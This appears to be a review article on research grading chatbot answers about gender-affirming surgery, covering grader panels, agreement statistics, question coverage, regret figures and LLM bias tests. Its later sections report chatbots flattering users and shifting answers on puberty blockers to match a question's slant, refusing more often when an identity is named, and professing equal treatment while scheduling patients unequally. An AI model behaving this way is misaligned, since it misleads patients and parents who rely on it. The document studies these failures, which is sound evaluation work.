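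Adebagbo and colleagues also compared sample text from five kinds of source. Text from YouTube and internet forums had lower reading grades than text from hospital websites and plastic-surgery journals, and respondents found it easier to read. So a young patient may avoid the hospital's page simply because it is hard to read. The five categories did not include chatbots, which could appeal to the same readers because they can explain a word on request, though the university-level answers that Snee and colleagues collected would have discouraged many of them.

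### Use since January 2024

The share of US adults who ask chatbots about their health rose from 16% in 2024 to 32% in December 2025, according to surveys described in Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024*. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) also reports 32%, for use in the past year. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) puts the figure at 34% in June 2026, and at 44% among adults under 30. About 18% of all adults had used a chatbot for health information they were uncomfortable talking about, which for some patients would include genital surgery.

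These polls don't report transgender people separately. If their use of chatbots for surgery questions had also doubled, the 6.7% would now be about 13%, but they may not have adopted chatbots as quickly as everyone else. In a 2025 study by Oliver Haimson and colleagues, summarised by the University of Michigan School of Information, non-binary, transgender and disabled people had more negative attitudes to AI than others. According to The Advocate, Haimson's team took up the subject after transgender people they were interviewing about augmented reality kept bringing up their doubts about AI.

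The most recent figures come from *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 73 people through Prolific in August and September 2026. The counts in this table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Group | People | Use a chatbot at least daily | Feel positive about chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 21 | 13 (62%) | 7 (33%) |
| Other LGBTQ+ | 40 | 30 (75%) | 29 (73%) |
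| Everyone else | 12 | 10 (83%) | 10 (83%) |

Most of the transgender respondents used a chatbot every day, but only a third felt positive about chatbots in general.

Hobbs and colleagues also asked about 15 situations in which a person might want advice. They report that 17.8% of the 21 transgender respondents had used a chatbot in at least one, but no whole number of people out of 21 gives that percentage. It does match 56 of the 315 possible person-situation pairs, which would mean that transgender respondents had used a chatbot in about 2.7 of the 15 situations on average.

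In 13 of the situations, the study's model estimated that transgender people were less likely than others to have used a chatbot. The exceptions were understanding gender-affirming care, where they were 2.5 percentage points more likely, and the side effects of medicines such as oestrogen or PrEP (a drug that prevents HIV), where they were 0.9 points more likely. This pattern is very weak evidence that people who distrust chatbots still use them where other information is hard to find. The interval for gender-affirming care runs from 5.9 points less likely to 18.1 points more likely, and the question on side effects doesn't separate oestrogen from PrEP.

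Twenty of the 73 respondents came from a second round of recruitment, which was open only to transgender men and women in the United States, while the first round was international. Some of the difference between transgender respondents and the rest could therefore be due to where they lived. The second round also excluded non-binary people, who made up the largest group in the 2024 survey.

Some respondents explained their choices in written answers. A transgender man asked a chatbot when to expect genital growth on testosterone because websites disagreed and he wanted a simple overview. Such an overview can hide disagreement between sources, and he may not have been able to tell whether the chatbot had resolved it correctly. Another transgender man avoided mentioning his gender because he feared that the government might use chatbots to track transgender people. A non-binary respondent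 preferred to look up medicines in trusted medical sources "since this is a big deal".

### What a lay rating can show

Lay readers are the right people to judge whether an answer is clear, and they can also tell whether it addresses the question, leaves a word unexplained, or sounds cold. Patients who have had the operation can judge more, such as whether the advice on getting dressed after chest surgery would have worked for them. The Rome study's abstract doesn't mention whether any lay rater was transgender or considering surgery.

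An omitted complication is much harder for a lay reader to notice. If an answer about phalloplasty lists infection and scarring but leaves out urethral fistula, a reader who has never heard of a fistula will credit the answer with covering the risks. Lay readers may even score a confidently worded, well-organised answer higher for completeness because it looks finished.

Researchers could test this by giving half of a group of lay readers a full answer and the other half the same answer with the mention of fistula removed. If both halves gave the same score for completeness, the score would be measuring the readers' impression of the answer. Repeating the test with residents would show how much their training helps, and the two results together would be more informative than a comparison of average EQIP scores.

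Ratings of helpfulness have a similar weakness, because they do little to separate good answers from bad ones if nearly everyone approves of what they get. In RAND's release *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 92% of the people aged 12 to 21 who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice called it somewhat or very helpful. The researchers caution that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users. In the paper behind the release, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 67% found the advice somewhat helpful and only 25% found it very helpful.

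*Both Patients and Plastic Surgeons prefer AI-Generated Microsurgical Information* (2024) compared ChatGPT's answers with a professional society's. Both groups preferred ChatGPT's, though possibly for different reasons.

### What people did with the answers

The raters in Rome scored text and had no decision of their own to make. The American survey asked about decisions, but a "positive influence" could mean that someone chose an operation, decided against one, or just felt calmer before an appointment. It could also mean that someone felt reassured by a wrong answer.

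Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 Prolific users for *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, and 63 of them had used chatbots for health information. About 48% of those 63 had followed the advice, and 19% had checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. The survey covered health in general, and changing a hormone dose on a chatbot's advice is much riskier than drinking more water.

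A study of gender-affirming care could follow people from their first question to a chatbot until their appointment. With their consent, it would save each conversation and ask what they did next, then have a clinician compare the chatbot's advice with their medical history. Hobbs and colleagues did part of this by asking respondents to share transcripts of their conversations. A transcript would show whether a patient mentioned an earlier blood clot before asking about oestrogen, but researchers would still need to ask her whether she took the chatbot's advice.

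## Who graded the answers

Physicians gave ChatGPT's mastectomy answers 8.8 for accuracy, but a different group might have given another score. Most of the studies give little information about their graders. A dash in the table means that the detail is missing from the abstract or, for Campos and Koss, from the full paper.

| Study | Number | Profession | Recruitment | Authors or their colleagues | Blinded | Trans or former patients |
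|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WPATH's 95 statements | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Rome, phalloplasty and top surgery | 30 | 15 plastic-surgery residents, 15 people outside health care | — | — | — | — |
| Tekin and colleagues | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Hirpara and colleagues | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Snee and colleagues | — | Physicians | — | — | — | — |
| Raquepo and colleagues | — | — | — | — | — | — |
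| Hassanzadeh and colleagues | 5 | "Expert reviewers" | — | — | Yes | — |
| Deb and colleagues | — | Cardiologists | — | — | — | — |
| Campos and colleagues | 4 | Experts in top surgery | — | — | — | — |
| Koss and colleagues | About 14 | Members of the public | Paid survey website | No | No, they rated their own use | Mostly trans or non-binary; patients — |

A dash isn't evidence of bad practice, because the full papers may include details that their abstracts omit, and a trans grader on a panel of four may not want to be identifiable to colleagues.

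The Iowa paper has four authors, all from one plastic-surgery department, and four raters. It doesn't say whether the authors were the raters. If they were, the lead author, who set up the ChatGPT account, also scored the replies.

Such gaps are common in medical chatbot research. In *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 evaluations and found that 41 (29%) reported blinding their graders, while 80 (56%) did not report whether graders were blinded. Studies of patient education had a median of four graders, the same number as in the Iowa study.

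The one "yes" for blinding in the table is incomplete, because the facial feminization abstract doesn't specify what the reviewers were blinded to. Hiding the chatbot's name would make the comparison between ChatGPT and Bard fairer. But the claim that answers improved over three months also requires that reviewers didn't know which round they were reading, because people who expect improvement tend to rate later answers higher.

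Blinding is harder when graders compare a chatbot with a website, because the website's logo and layout can reveal the source. A team could paste both texts into the same plain format, but that would remove some of the features scored with mEQIP. One person could score those features from the originals while the blinded graders judged the wording and medical content.

### What ICC and Cronbach's alpha measure

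Campos and colleagues report two measures of how closely their graders' marks matched. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from differences between the answers rather than between the graders. It is 1 when the graders all agree on the mark for each answer, and close to 0 when the marks barely distinguish one answer from another.

Psychologists use Cronbach's alpha to check whether the questions in a questionnaire measure the same thing. Here the graders take the place of the questions. For *k* graders, the formula is:

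alpha = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the graders' variances ÷ variance of the answers' total marks)

A made-up panel shows how the two differ. Four surgeons mark five answers about top surgery out of 10.

| Answer about | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Grader 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scars | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Drains | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Nipple sensation | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Lifting the arms | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
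| Smoking | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

The graders' variances add up to 15.5 and the variance of the five totals is 59.2, so alpha is 0.98. The single-grader ICC for exact agreement is 0.94. If grader 4 had taken two points off every answer, alpha would still be 0.98, because the gaps between that grader's scores would be the same, but the ICC would fall to 0.73. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting correlation and agreement separately because scores can rise and fall together without being the same.

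### How four graders can share an error

Suppose the answer about lifting the arms told every patient to keep their elbows at their sides for six weeks, but good research had shown that this was unnecessary and left some people with stiff shoulders. If all four surgeons worked in a department that gives this instruction, they might well award the 9s and the 10 in the table, when a fair mark might be 4. The panel's average across all five answers would then be 7.05 when it should be 6.0. Alpha and the ICC would be just as high, because neither formula includes the correct mark.

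Adding more graders from the same department wouldn't help much, because averaging doesn't reduce the errors they share. If each grader's mark has a personal error and a department-wide error, each with a standard deviation of one point, the error in the panel's average has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/4), or 1.12 points, with four graders, and 1.00 with a hundred. With four graders from four departments, it would be √(1/4 + 1/4), or 0.71, if the departments' errors were unrelated. The real gain would be smaller, because surgeons who attend the same conferences share some errors across departments.

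Campos and colleagues report an ICC of 0.96 and an alpha of 0.96 for ChatGPT's text, and an ICC of 0.89 and an alpha of 0.84 for the plastic surgeons' pages. They call both ICCs excellent, although the scale printed under their table uses that word only for values above 0.9.

The same table says these ICCs cover the 18 content items, which can't be right for ChatGPT. Its average of 17 out of 18 means that the four graders together withheld four points. The ICC would be 1 if they all withheld the point for the same item, and about 0.8 at most otherwise. The ICCs may cover all 36 items. In that case, some of the agreement came from items on which careful readers should rarely differ, such as whether the text had a date.

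### The case for specialists, and its limits

Specialists are the only group that can check from experience everything an answer says about urgent symptoms, how often complications occur, which techniques suit which bodies and what recovery normally looks like. For example, a surgeon who has treated a haematoma, a collection of blood under the skin, knows that a patient with sudden swelling on one side of the chest should call the clinic that day. An answer that told the patient to wait for the next appointment would alarm her but might reassure a lay reader.

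Few surgeons perform gender-affirming surgery. *Gender-Affirming Surgeons’ Attitudes toward Social Media Communication with Patients* describes a shortage so severe that most patients with a local surgical team have only one to choose from. A researcher looking for five experts is therefore likely to ask colleagues, or people who trained with them.

Specialists who grade the answers also provide the treatment, and it's hard to say which way that would bias their marks. A surgeon might give higher marks to an answer that presents the operation favourably, or lower marks to a chatbot that competes with her consultations. The experts in Campos's study scored ChatGPT well above pages published by the plastic surgeons' own society, which would be surprising if loyalty to the profession had biased their marks.

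Graders' habits may affect their ratings more than their financial interests do. In *Assessment of Appearance-related Questions About Breast Reconstruction*, surgeons rated questions that ChatGPT had suggested for patients to ask. One surgeon rated three of them poorly, including one about how reconstructed breasts would look in different lighting or clothing, because they were "not typically discussed" at that stage. A patient might want to ask these questions because nobody had brought the subjects up.

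A grader's seniority can also affect the marks. *Evaluation of ChatGPT Responses About Sexual Activity After Total Hip Arthroplasty* used observers with different levels of experience, and ChatGPT's answers did not meet the high expectations of the younger surgeons. A panel of only department heads might have given higher marks.

### Two questions to test the arguments

"When can I lift my arms after top surgery?" is a question for specialists, because the answer depends on the technique and on how the wounds are healing. A surgeon would quickly spot advice that was dangerously early. Her income would hardly affect her judgment, since she gains nothing by saying four weeks instead of two.

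A grader's department matters, because surgeons set different limits and may treat their own as the correct answer. Whether that is a mistake depends on who is asking. Latt, Aung and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information*, tested chatbots on questions from callers to a Melbourne clinic. Doctors with long experience of the clinic's patients judged standard ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, correct 82% of the time on general questions but only 39% on questions about the clinic itself. Local knowledge was the right standard there, because the callers had phoned that clinic. Someone asking a chatbot about top surgery could be any surgeon's patient, so a good answer would explain that limits vary and tell them to follow their own surgeon's.

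A surgeon grading a reply to "Is surgery right for me?" can check whether it mentions medical reasons to wait, describes realistic results and covers the main risks. But her training doesn't equip her to judge how much a flat chest matters to the person asking, compared with scars and a loss of sensation. Her patients are also a selected group, because people who decide against surgery have little reason to see her. She may also have a financial interest in replies that nudge hesitant readers towards a consultation.

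The biggest problem with grading these answers is that graders may share the same view of the treatment. Four surgeons who regard the benefits as well established could agree closely on a high mark, while four clinicians who consider the evidence too weak could do the same on a low one. Using only trans graders wouldn't solve this, because people who are happy with surgery, regret it or never wanted it may read the same answer very differently.

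Specialists from several clinics could grade an answer about lifting the arms largely on their own, with former patients checking that the advice is practical. When the question is whether to have surgery, the specialists should grade the medical facts and leave part of the judgement to others.

### Guideline contributors among the researchers

Loren Schechter and Shane Morrison, who helped write the Standards of Care 8, were among the ten researchers who tested ChatGPT on the guideline's recommendations. The paper credits all ten with taking part in the investigation, but its abstract doesn't identify who classified the replies. The paper lists no competing interests for either surgeon, but such statements often focus on financial ties, and work on a guideline is a professional tie.

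Their involvement probably had little effect on the classification. The task was to decide whether a reply agreed with a statement, and someone who helped write the guideline is well placed to know what its statements mean. Their involvement could have had more influence on the choice of WPATH as the standard, or on how favourably the paper interprets a chatbot's agreement with it. Two people with no connection to WPATH could reclassify the 95 replies in a day or so, which would settle any doubt about the count.

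### Affirming clinicians and trans graders

Deb and colleagues had "LGBTQ-affirming" cardiologists grade the answers about heart risk. The term refers to the cardiologists' approach to care and doesn't necessarily mean they are LGBTQ themselves. This is clearer in the French abstract, which describes them as cardiologists with an affirming approach to caring for LGBTQ people.

The paper's four authors work at four different institutions. If they did the grading, the grades are less likely to reflect one department's habits than in the Iowa study. But choosing affirming doctors means selecting graders partly by viewpoint, which is another reason to score medical accuracy and cultural sensitivity separately.

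Minority patients may notice things that sympathetic doctors miss. Christiansen, Eriksson and Fagerström (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbots as Digital Adjuncts for Sexual Health Information*, note that men who have sex with men can face heterosexual assumptions in prostate-cancer care. They add that research on chatbots has paid more attention to accuracy and safety than to how answers are framed and experienced. An answer about top surgery has a similar problem if its facts are all correct but it assumes that a non-binary reader wants to look like a man.

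The survey by Koss and colleagues is the only study in the table that reports asking trans people what they thought of the answers. Some who had used ChatGPT to learn about surgery wanted more detail on costs (23.1%) and recovery (15.4%). These percentages match three and two people out of 13, so they suggest what to test but can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT leaves these details out.

### Panels in other fields

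The Melbourne study used questions from real callers. Three physicians, who all co-wrote the paper, agreed on definitions, practised on five questions, then independently scored the answers to the other 195. They saw the answers in random order, without the chatbots' names. When two agreed and the third didn't, they met to settle the difference.

This is more careful than anything reported in the table above, but the statistics treat the physicians' ratings as independent. The paper counts three ratings for each of 192 questions as 576 separate results, which gives ChatGPT's 64.8% a confidence interval of about 61% to 69%. Three colleagues' ratings of one answer provide less evidence than ratings of three different answers, and counting each question once would widen the interval to about 58% to 72%.

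Other teams have involved patients or their families. Huang and colleagues studied chatbot advice on hypospadias, a condition in which the opening of the urethra is on the underside of the penis. They had 34 caregivers choose the ten most important of 40 questions, and compared what caregivers and clinicians cared about in the answers.

Patients and surgeons can also judge the same replies on different grounds. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Hip and Knee Arthroplasty*, a review, describes a study of questions about recovery from knee replacement. Surgeons rated 73.3% of ChatGPT's answers appropriate, and the same share of nurses' answers. Among patients, 53.8% preferred ChatGPT's answers and 34.0% preferred the nurses', yet 92.1% were unsure about trusting AI for this purpose. If only patients had graded the answers, the study would have favored ChatGPT without showing whether its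 advice was sound.

*Assessing ChatGPT's Capability in Addressing Thyroid Cancer Patient Queries* broke its ratings down by type of healthcare provider, so readers can see whether one profession was stricter than another. *Performance of large language models as an information resource*, which evaluated answers about missed periods caused by changes in the brain's hormone signals, had three blinded experts rate each answer and a fourth settle disagreements. This method works well for factual questions, but on contested ones it replaces a real difference of opinion with a single rating.

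None of these studies put clinicians, patients and methodologists (specialists in research methods) on the same panel. The 2026 appraisal of WPATH's guideline had six clinicians and two methodologists, but no patients.

### A panel that could settle more

A panel of 12 would be large enough to include the main sources of disagreement. Four members could be surgeons from different clinics, and two could be non-surgical clinicians who treat these patients, one of them critical of the current guidelines. Another four could be people with direct experience: one satisfied with surgery, one who had complications or regrets, one who decided against it and one still deciding. The last two would be methodologists. The researchers would recruit by open advertisement, exclude themselves and their departments, pay all members, and publish the members' interests.

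Patients would choose the questions, as the caregivers did in the hypospadias study. The panel would then write its marking rules before seeing any answers. McKinney and colleagues note that researchers commonly use the Delphi method for this, in which members vote in several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds.

The surgeons would check techniques, complications and aftercare, and the methodologists would compare claims about benefit and regret with the published research. The people with experience would judge whether the advice was clear and usable. All 12 graders would say whether a reply pushed the reader towards or away from surgery. They would each mark the replies alone, as plain text in shuffled order, and the researchers would save those marks before any discussion.

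The researchers could check whether graders share the same errors by mixing in ten replies that each contain a mistake. Outside experts would choose the mistakes, on points where the evidence is solid. If a panel agreed closely but caught only four of the ten, its agreement would be little evidence that its grades were correct.

Twelve people can't read thousands of replies. McKinney and colleagues describe having a language model grade them while people check a sample of its marks. They advise choosing a model from a different family than those being tested, because models can give higher marks to output from their own family. This method would suit the question about lifting the arms, where the panel could agree on what a safe answer contains. For "Is surgery right for me?", the researchers should publish each group's marks and reasons instead of one average.

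## Questions the studies mostly left out

Even a well-chosen panel can grade only ChatGPT's answers to the questions researchers asked. Most teams asked about the details of an operation. Few are known to have asked about fertility or puberty blockers, and none are known to have asked about regret.

### Where the questions came from

Tekin and colleagues based their questions on guideline recommendations and on what patients often ask. Guidelines deal with decisions clinicians make, such as which tests to run before prescribing oestrogen, so a guideline usually contains the answer to a question drawn from it. Guidelines are a poor source of questions about price, time off work or second thoughts.

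Snee and colleagues took their ten mastectomy questions from online forums and physicians' websites. Surgeons write FAQ pages for people who might book an operation, so those pages probably concentrate on scars and recovery. Forum members also discuss doubts, bad results and ways to get hormones without a doctor. But the ten questions covered the time before and after surgery, which assumes that the patient will have it.

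The ChatGPT study's abstract names only forums and websites as sources, but the same group had a more direct one. *Perioperative Patient-Initiated Communication in Gender-Affirming Mastectomy* (Lava, Snee and colleagues, 2024) counted 659 phone calls and messages from patients and came out six months before the ChatGPT study. All four researchers on the ChatGPT study also worked on the message study.

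Campos and colleagues adapted the content items of a checklist written for any treatment. The items covered a broad range of topics, including alternatives to treatment, but none addressed a topic specific to gender-affirming care, such as the effect of hormones on fertility. Raquepo and colleagues used search phrases for phalloplasty from the forearm, thigh, back and abdomen. Someone who knows enough to search for "forearm phalloplasty" has probably already decided to have surgery.

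Studies in other fields have used a wider range of questions. *Assessing the Accuracy of Responses by the Language Model ChatGPT* used 151 questions about weight-loss surgery, collected from professional societies, health institutions and Facebook support groups. Surgeons rated 93.8% of ChatGPT's answers on effectiveness, eligibility and choice of procedure as comprehensive, but only 66.7% of those in the "other" category. A team limited to ten questions would probably have dropped the miscellaneous ones first, which would have raised ChatGPT's average.

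### Fifty-seven questions by subject

Four of the studies give the number of questions and enough detail to sort them roughly by subject.

| Subject | Tekin | Snee | Hassanzadeh | Campos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 2 | 10 | 9 | 18 | 39 (68%) |
| Hormone therapy | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 (7%) |
| Side effects and long-term care | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 (7%) |
| Terms and definitions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 (5%) |
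| Other | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 (12%) |

The count is coarse because the abstracts by Tekin, Snee and Hassanzadeh don't list individual questions. Tekin's 20 could include one about fertility, for instance, and Snee's ten could include one about regret. But 37 of the 57 questions come from studies that each covered only chest surgery or only facial surgery. None of the studies that graded answers focused specifically on vaginoplasty.

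### What patients ask

Fotouhi and colleagues collected 90 questions from Google using four phrases: "gender-affirming surgery", "transgender surgery", "top surgery" and "bottom surgery" (genital surgery). Cost accounted for 27% of the questions, technical details of surgery for 23% and preparation for 11%. The abstract doesn't break down the other 39%.

Cost was the largest category named, but the chatbot studies barely covered it. ChatGPT's replies in the Ankara study discussed insurance, so that question set included something on it, and the mEQIP checklist has one item on costs and insurance. That makes at least two questions out of 57.

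Questions about hormones alone had little chance of appearing in Google's list, because all four search phrases contain the word "surgery". Students, relatives and opponents of the treatments also use Google, and a search record doesn't show which searches came from patients.

Lava and colleagues studied messages from actual patients. All 352 had a mastectomy from the same surgeon between February 2018 and November 2022. The team counted the patients' reasons for contacting the clinic in the 30 days before surgery and the 30 days after. In this table, a dash means the paper's text gives no count.

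| Subject | Before surgery (215 messages) | After surgery (444 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative matters | 66 (31%) | 70 (16%) |
| Requirements before surgery | 43 (20%) | — |
| Cost and insurance | 33 (15%) | — |
| Wound care | — | 77 (17%) |
| Limits on activity | — | 60 (14%) |
| Drainage | — | 56 (13%) |
| Swelling | — | 37 (8%) |

Some of the topics patients raised would make good test questions. Patients raised returning to work or taking leave 19 times before surgery and 55 times after it. Twenty of the questions before surgery were about stopping medicines such as testosterone injections. A chatbot could easily give wrong answers about stopping medicines, and a question set on hormones or surgery might not cover it.

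The paper's totals are inconsistent. It reports that 285 patients, or 74.6%, contacted the clinic, but 285 out of 352 is 81%. Its breakdown by use of surgical drains adds up to 252 out of 351, or 72%. These discrepancies don't affect the counts by subject.

These patients had already chosen an operation and a surgeon. People who decided against surgery sent no messages during this period, and patients with doubts might not want to share them with the surgeon's office. The messages would also miss regret that began two years later.

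Of the sources here, only the San Francisco survey, *Exploring the role of ChatGPT in decision making for gender-affirming surgery*, covers what people had looked up on ChatGPT itself. Facial feminization, facial masculinization and mastectomy each made up 18.2% of the topics, and metoidioplasty, phalloplasty and breast augmentation each made up 13.6%. These percentages fit 22 selections, with four for each of the first three operations, three for each of the other three and one left over, which is too few to support a ranking. The survey also found that 30% of these users had looked for information about surgeons. A wrong answer about surgeons could send a patient to someone who doesn't perform the operation, but only the Ankara abstract mentions replies about where to have surgery.

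### Missing or rare subjects

In *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025) wrote 38 prompts about the health of lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, queer, intersex and asexual people, and published all of them. They wanted to find bias and error rather than grade patient leaflets, and their prompts cover some of the questions the surgical studies left out.

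| Subject | Closest match in the studies |
|---|---|
| Puberty blockers and treatment of minors | Three prompts by Chang and colleagues; perhaps some WPATH statements |
| Regret and detransition | None known |
| Certainty of benefit | Checklist items on benefits |
| Fertility | One prompt by Chang and colleagues |
| Hormones without a prescription | None known |
| Legal access | None known |
| Non-binary people's goals | None known |
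| Whether to transition at all | A checklist item on alternatives, including no treatment |
| Follow-up questions | None known |

The 95 WPATH recommendations that a team gave ChatGPT in 2023 are a partial exception to several of these gaps. WPATH's Standards of Care 8 has chapters on adolescents, children and non-binary people, although the study's abstract doesn't identify which chapters its statements came from. Even if ChatGPT agrees with a recommendation about assessing adolescents, that doesn't show how it would answer a parent who asks whether her 13-year-old should take puberty blockers.

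Some research has looked at whether the answers convey uncertainty about risks. When Williamson and colleagues asked how hormones affect stroke and seizure, most of the replies reflected the uncertainty in the field. Researchers could check for the same caution about benefits by asking "Will top surgery make me less depressed?", since the research doesn't support a confident yes or a confident no.

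Deb and colleagues gave restrictive state laws as a reason patients might turn to chatbots, but their study was about heart risks. A patient might first want to know whether her state still allows the treatment at her age. Researchers could check a chatbot's reply against the statute if they recorded the date of the answer. A model that can't search the web might give an outdated law.

People who can't get an appointment sometimes buy hormones online without a prescription. If a chatbot only refuses to discuss this, the person may go back to a forum for the dose. A chatbot that supplies a dosing plan may help someone with a history of blood clots take oestrogen without any checks. A safer reply would explain the dangers, the warning signs of a clot, and how to get blood tests and find a prescriber. A panel could agree in advance on most of what such a reply should include.

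Some non-binary people want only certain effects of a standard treatment. They might ask, for example, whether a low dose of testosterone can deepen the voice without causing facial hair, but nobody can choose which effects they get. Chang and colleagues included only one prompt about a non-binary patient, and it concerns giving up smoking.

None of the studies reports grading a conversation, although patients can ask a chatbot follow-up questions. Campos and colleagues mention such questions only as a reason ChatGPT's answers might vary. Suppose ChatGPT tells a patient not to lift anything heavy after chest surgery. She asks whether a toddler counts, then writes that nobody else is home to pick him up. Its third reply would show whether it sticks to safe advice under pressure and whether it offers practical help, such as suggesting that the child climb onto her lap. Researchers could send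 the same three messages to every model and grade only the last answer.

### "How many people regret surgery?"

The most commonly quoted rate of regret after gender-affirming surgery is under 1%, from a 2021 systematic review in which Bustos and colleagues pooled 27 studies. A 2022 opinion article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* also put typical rates below 1%, so a chatbot trained on medical writing was probably exposed to the number many times.

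Cohn (2025), in *Censorship of Essential Debate in Gender Medicine Research*, argues that nobody knows the rate. Cohn works for the Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine, the sceptical organisation that also funded the appraisal of WPATH's guideline. Cohn notes that 23 of the 27 studies, with 97% of the participants, had a moderate to high risk of bias, which Bustos and colleagues had themselves called a big barrier to generalising. Cohn adds that all 27 studies followed patients for too short a time, lost touch with too many of them, or both, and that follow-up probably needs to last at least ten years.

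In a hypothetical example, a clinic operates on 1,000 people and later reaches 700, of whom seven, or 1%, regret surgery. If the missing 300 regret it at the same rate, the overall rate is also 1%, but it is 2.2% if their rate is five times as high and 10.7% if a third of them regret it. There is no way to tell from the 700 answers which rate is right. Pooling 27 such studies doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate more precise for the people who answered.

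Short follow-up causes a different problem, since a patient who comes to regret surgery in year eight counts as satisfied in a study that ended in year two.

Regret can also be defined in different ways. A researcher could count people who ask for reversal surgery, tell their clinic they regret the operation, or report regret on an anonymous questionnaire. The questionnaire would probably produce the highest number. One patient may be glad she transitioned but wish she had chosen another surgeon. Another may stop hormones because of side effects or family pressure and still be happy with his chest surgery. Under some definitions he has detransitioned, even though he doesn't regret the surgery. Other people regret surgery but never detransition.

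One reasonable reply to Cohn is that patients also drop out of studies because they move house or feel well, not only because they are unhappy. Another is that the overall regret rate in the invented clinic would reach 10% only if 31% of the missing patients regretted surgery, 31 times the rate among those who answered. That is possible but would need some evidence. Unreliable studies also don't show that regret is common, and Cohn claims only that the rate is unknown.

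The quality of the criticism is also disputed. Cohn cites an umbrella review (a review of reviews) that rated the review by Bustos and colleagues as low quality. By Cohn's account, an editor at the *New England Journal of Medicine* had very little confidence in the umbrella review, partly because it had not been peer reviewed and partly because it disagreed with medical societies' guidelines. Cohn replies that an expert in review methods from McMaster University led the umbrella review, and that the journal's own article had relied on two unpublished papers. Disagreement with the guidelines is a weak objection when the guidelines are part of the dispute. The lack of peer review is a fairer objection, but it doesn't remove the problems with follow-up.

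So the low figure deserves a place in the answer, with its weaknesses attached. A good reply to an adult might read:

> Studies usually report that about 1% of patients or fewer regret surgery. The real figure could be higher, because many studies lost touch with patients or ended after a few years, and they counted regret in different ways. Some people regret the decision, and others are unhappy with the result. There isn't a reliable figure for every operation or age group. You could ask your surgeon how long they follow their patients and what help they offer anyone who is unhappy afterwards.

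On the tools used in these studies, that reply would score little higher than a bare "less than 1%". The mEQIP checklist gives a point for stating risks in numbers, which the bare figure would earn. Graders who trust the pooled estimate might mark the longer answer down as alarming, while graders who agree with Cohn might mark it down for mentioning 1% at all. A team could limit the effect of graders' own views by awarding separate points for the published figure, the follow-up problem and the different meanings of regret. The bare figure would then earn only the first point, and a reply that stated a high rate as fact would lose that point.

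### Errors that other prompts found

Chang and colleagues gave their 38 prompts to the May 2024 versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o and a private Stanford system that ran on GPT-4. Some prompts were single questions, and others were invented clinical notes with a task attached. Twenty-one mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity, and 17 were matching versions that did not. Three medical students used criteria agreed with specialists to grade the replies, without knowing which model had written them.

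Depending on the model, the students rated 43% to 62% of replies inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an identity and 47% to 65% when it didn't. Naming an identity therefore didn't clearly raise the overall failure rate, but it led to different mistakes, and the team judged the bias to be more severe in replies to prompts that named one.

Five of the 21 prompts were directly about puberty blockers, hormones or gender-affirming surgery. In one, a trans man asked whether testosterone would make him infertile. Gemini warned him that it would suppress his sperm production and suggested freezing sperm. He doesn't produce sperm, so the answer should have covered his eggs, his ovaries and the chance of pregnancy. Anyone who understood the question could catch this error, whatever they thought of the treatment.

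Another prompt was about eGFR, an estimate of kidney function from a blood test, in a trans man. Claude replied that phalloplasty could affect the estimate's accuracy. The operation has no direct effect on the test. Its complications can block urine flow and harm the kidneys, but Claude didn't mention them.

The prompts on puberty blockers tested sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with the view in a question. The team asked why the drugs are dangerous for a trans child, why they are not dangerous, and what their benefits and risks are. Stanford's GPT-4 system gave three different pictures:

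- Asked about danger, it raised possible psychological harm without mentioning possible psychological benefit.
- Asked why the drugs are not dangerous, it claimed that bone density typically recovers after treatment, which research has not established.
- Asked the neutral question, it covered benefits and risks in a way the graders considered balanced.

The same chatbot could confirm the opinions of both a worried parent and a hopeful teenager if their questions reflected those opinions. A study that used only neutrally worded questions would record a good answer and miss this effect.

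The graders' notes describe puberty blockers as very helpful when clinicians use them appropriately, a view that critics of the guidelines dispute, so their standard was not entirely neutral. The neutral prompt also mistakenly refers to "GnRH antagonists". Doctors usually delay puberty with GnRH agonists, which overstimulate the pituitary gland until it stops signalling. GPT-4 repeated the wrong term and still got a favourable review.

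Claude refused to answer three of the 21 prompts that mentioned an identity and none of the 17 that didn't. This is weak evidence of discrimination, because if three refusals fell at random among the 38 prompts, all three would land in the larger group about 16% of the time. The two groups also didn't contain the same questions, since four of the 21 had no matching version.

Direct questions may not reveal some biases. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) had seven models schedule appointments by choosing which of two invented patients, one transgender and one not, would get a single slot. The OpenAI and Gemini models gave more of the appointments for HIV tests, other sexually transmitted infections and mental health to the transgender patient. Most models favoured the other patient for gynaecology and breast care. Yet when asked directly,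 every model answered that both patients deserved equal treatment. Giving both patients equally urgent symptoms reduced the scheduling differences but didn't remove them.

These results are a reason for evaluations to include a question about cervical screening for a trans man, preferably paired with one that differs only in the patient's identity. They don't show that a chatbot would give him bad advice, because scheduling is a different task from answering patients.

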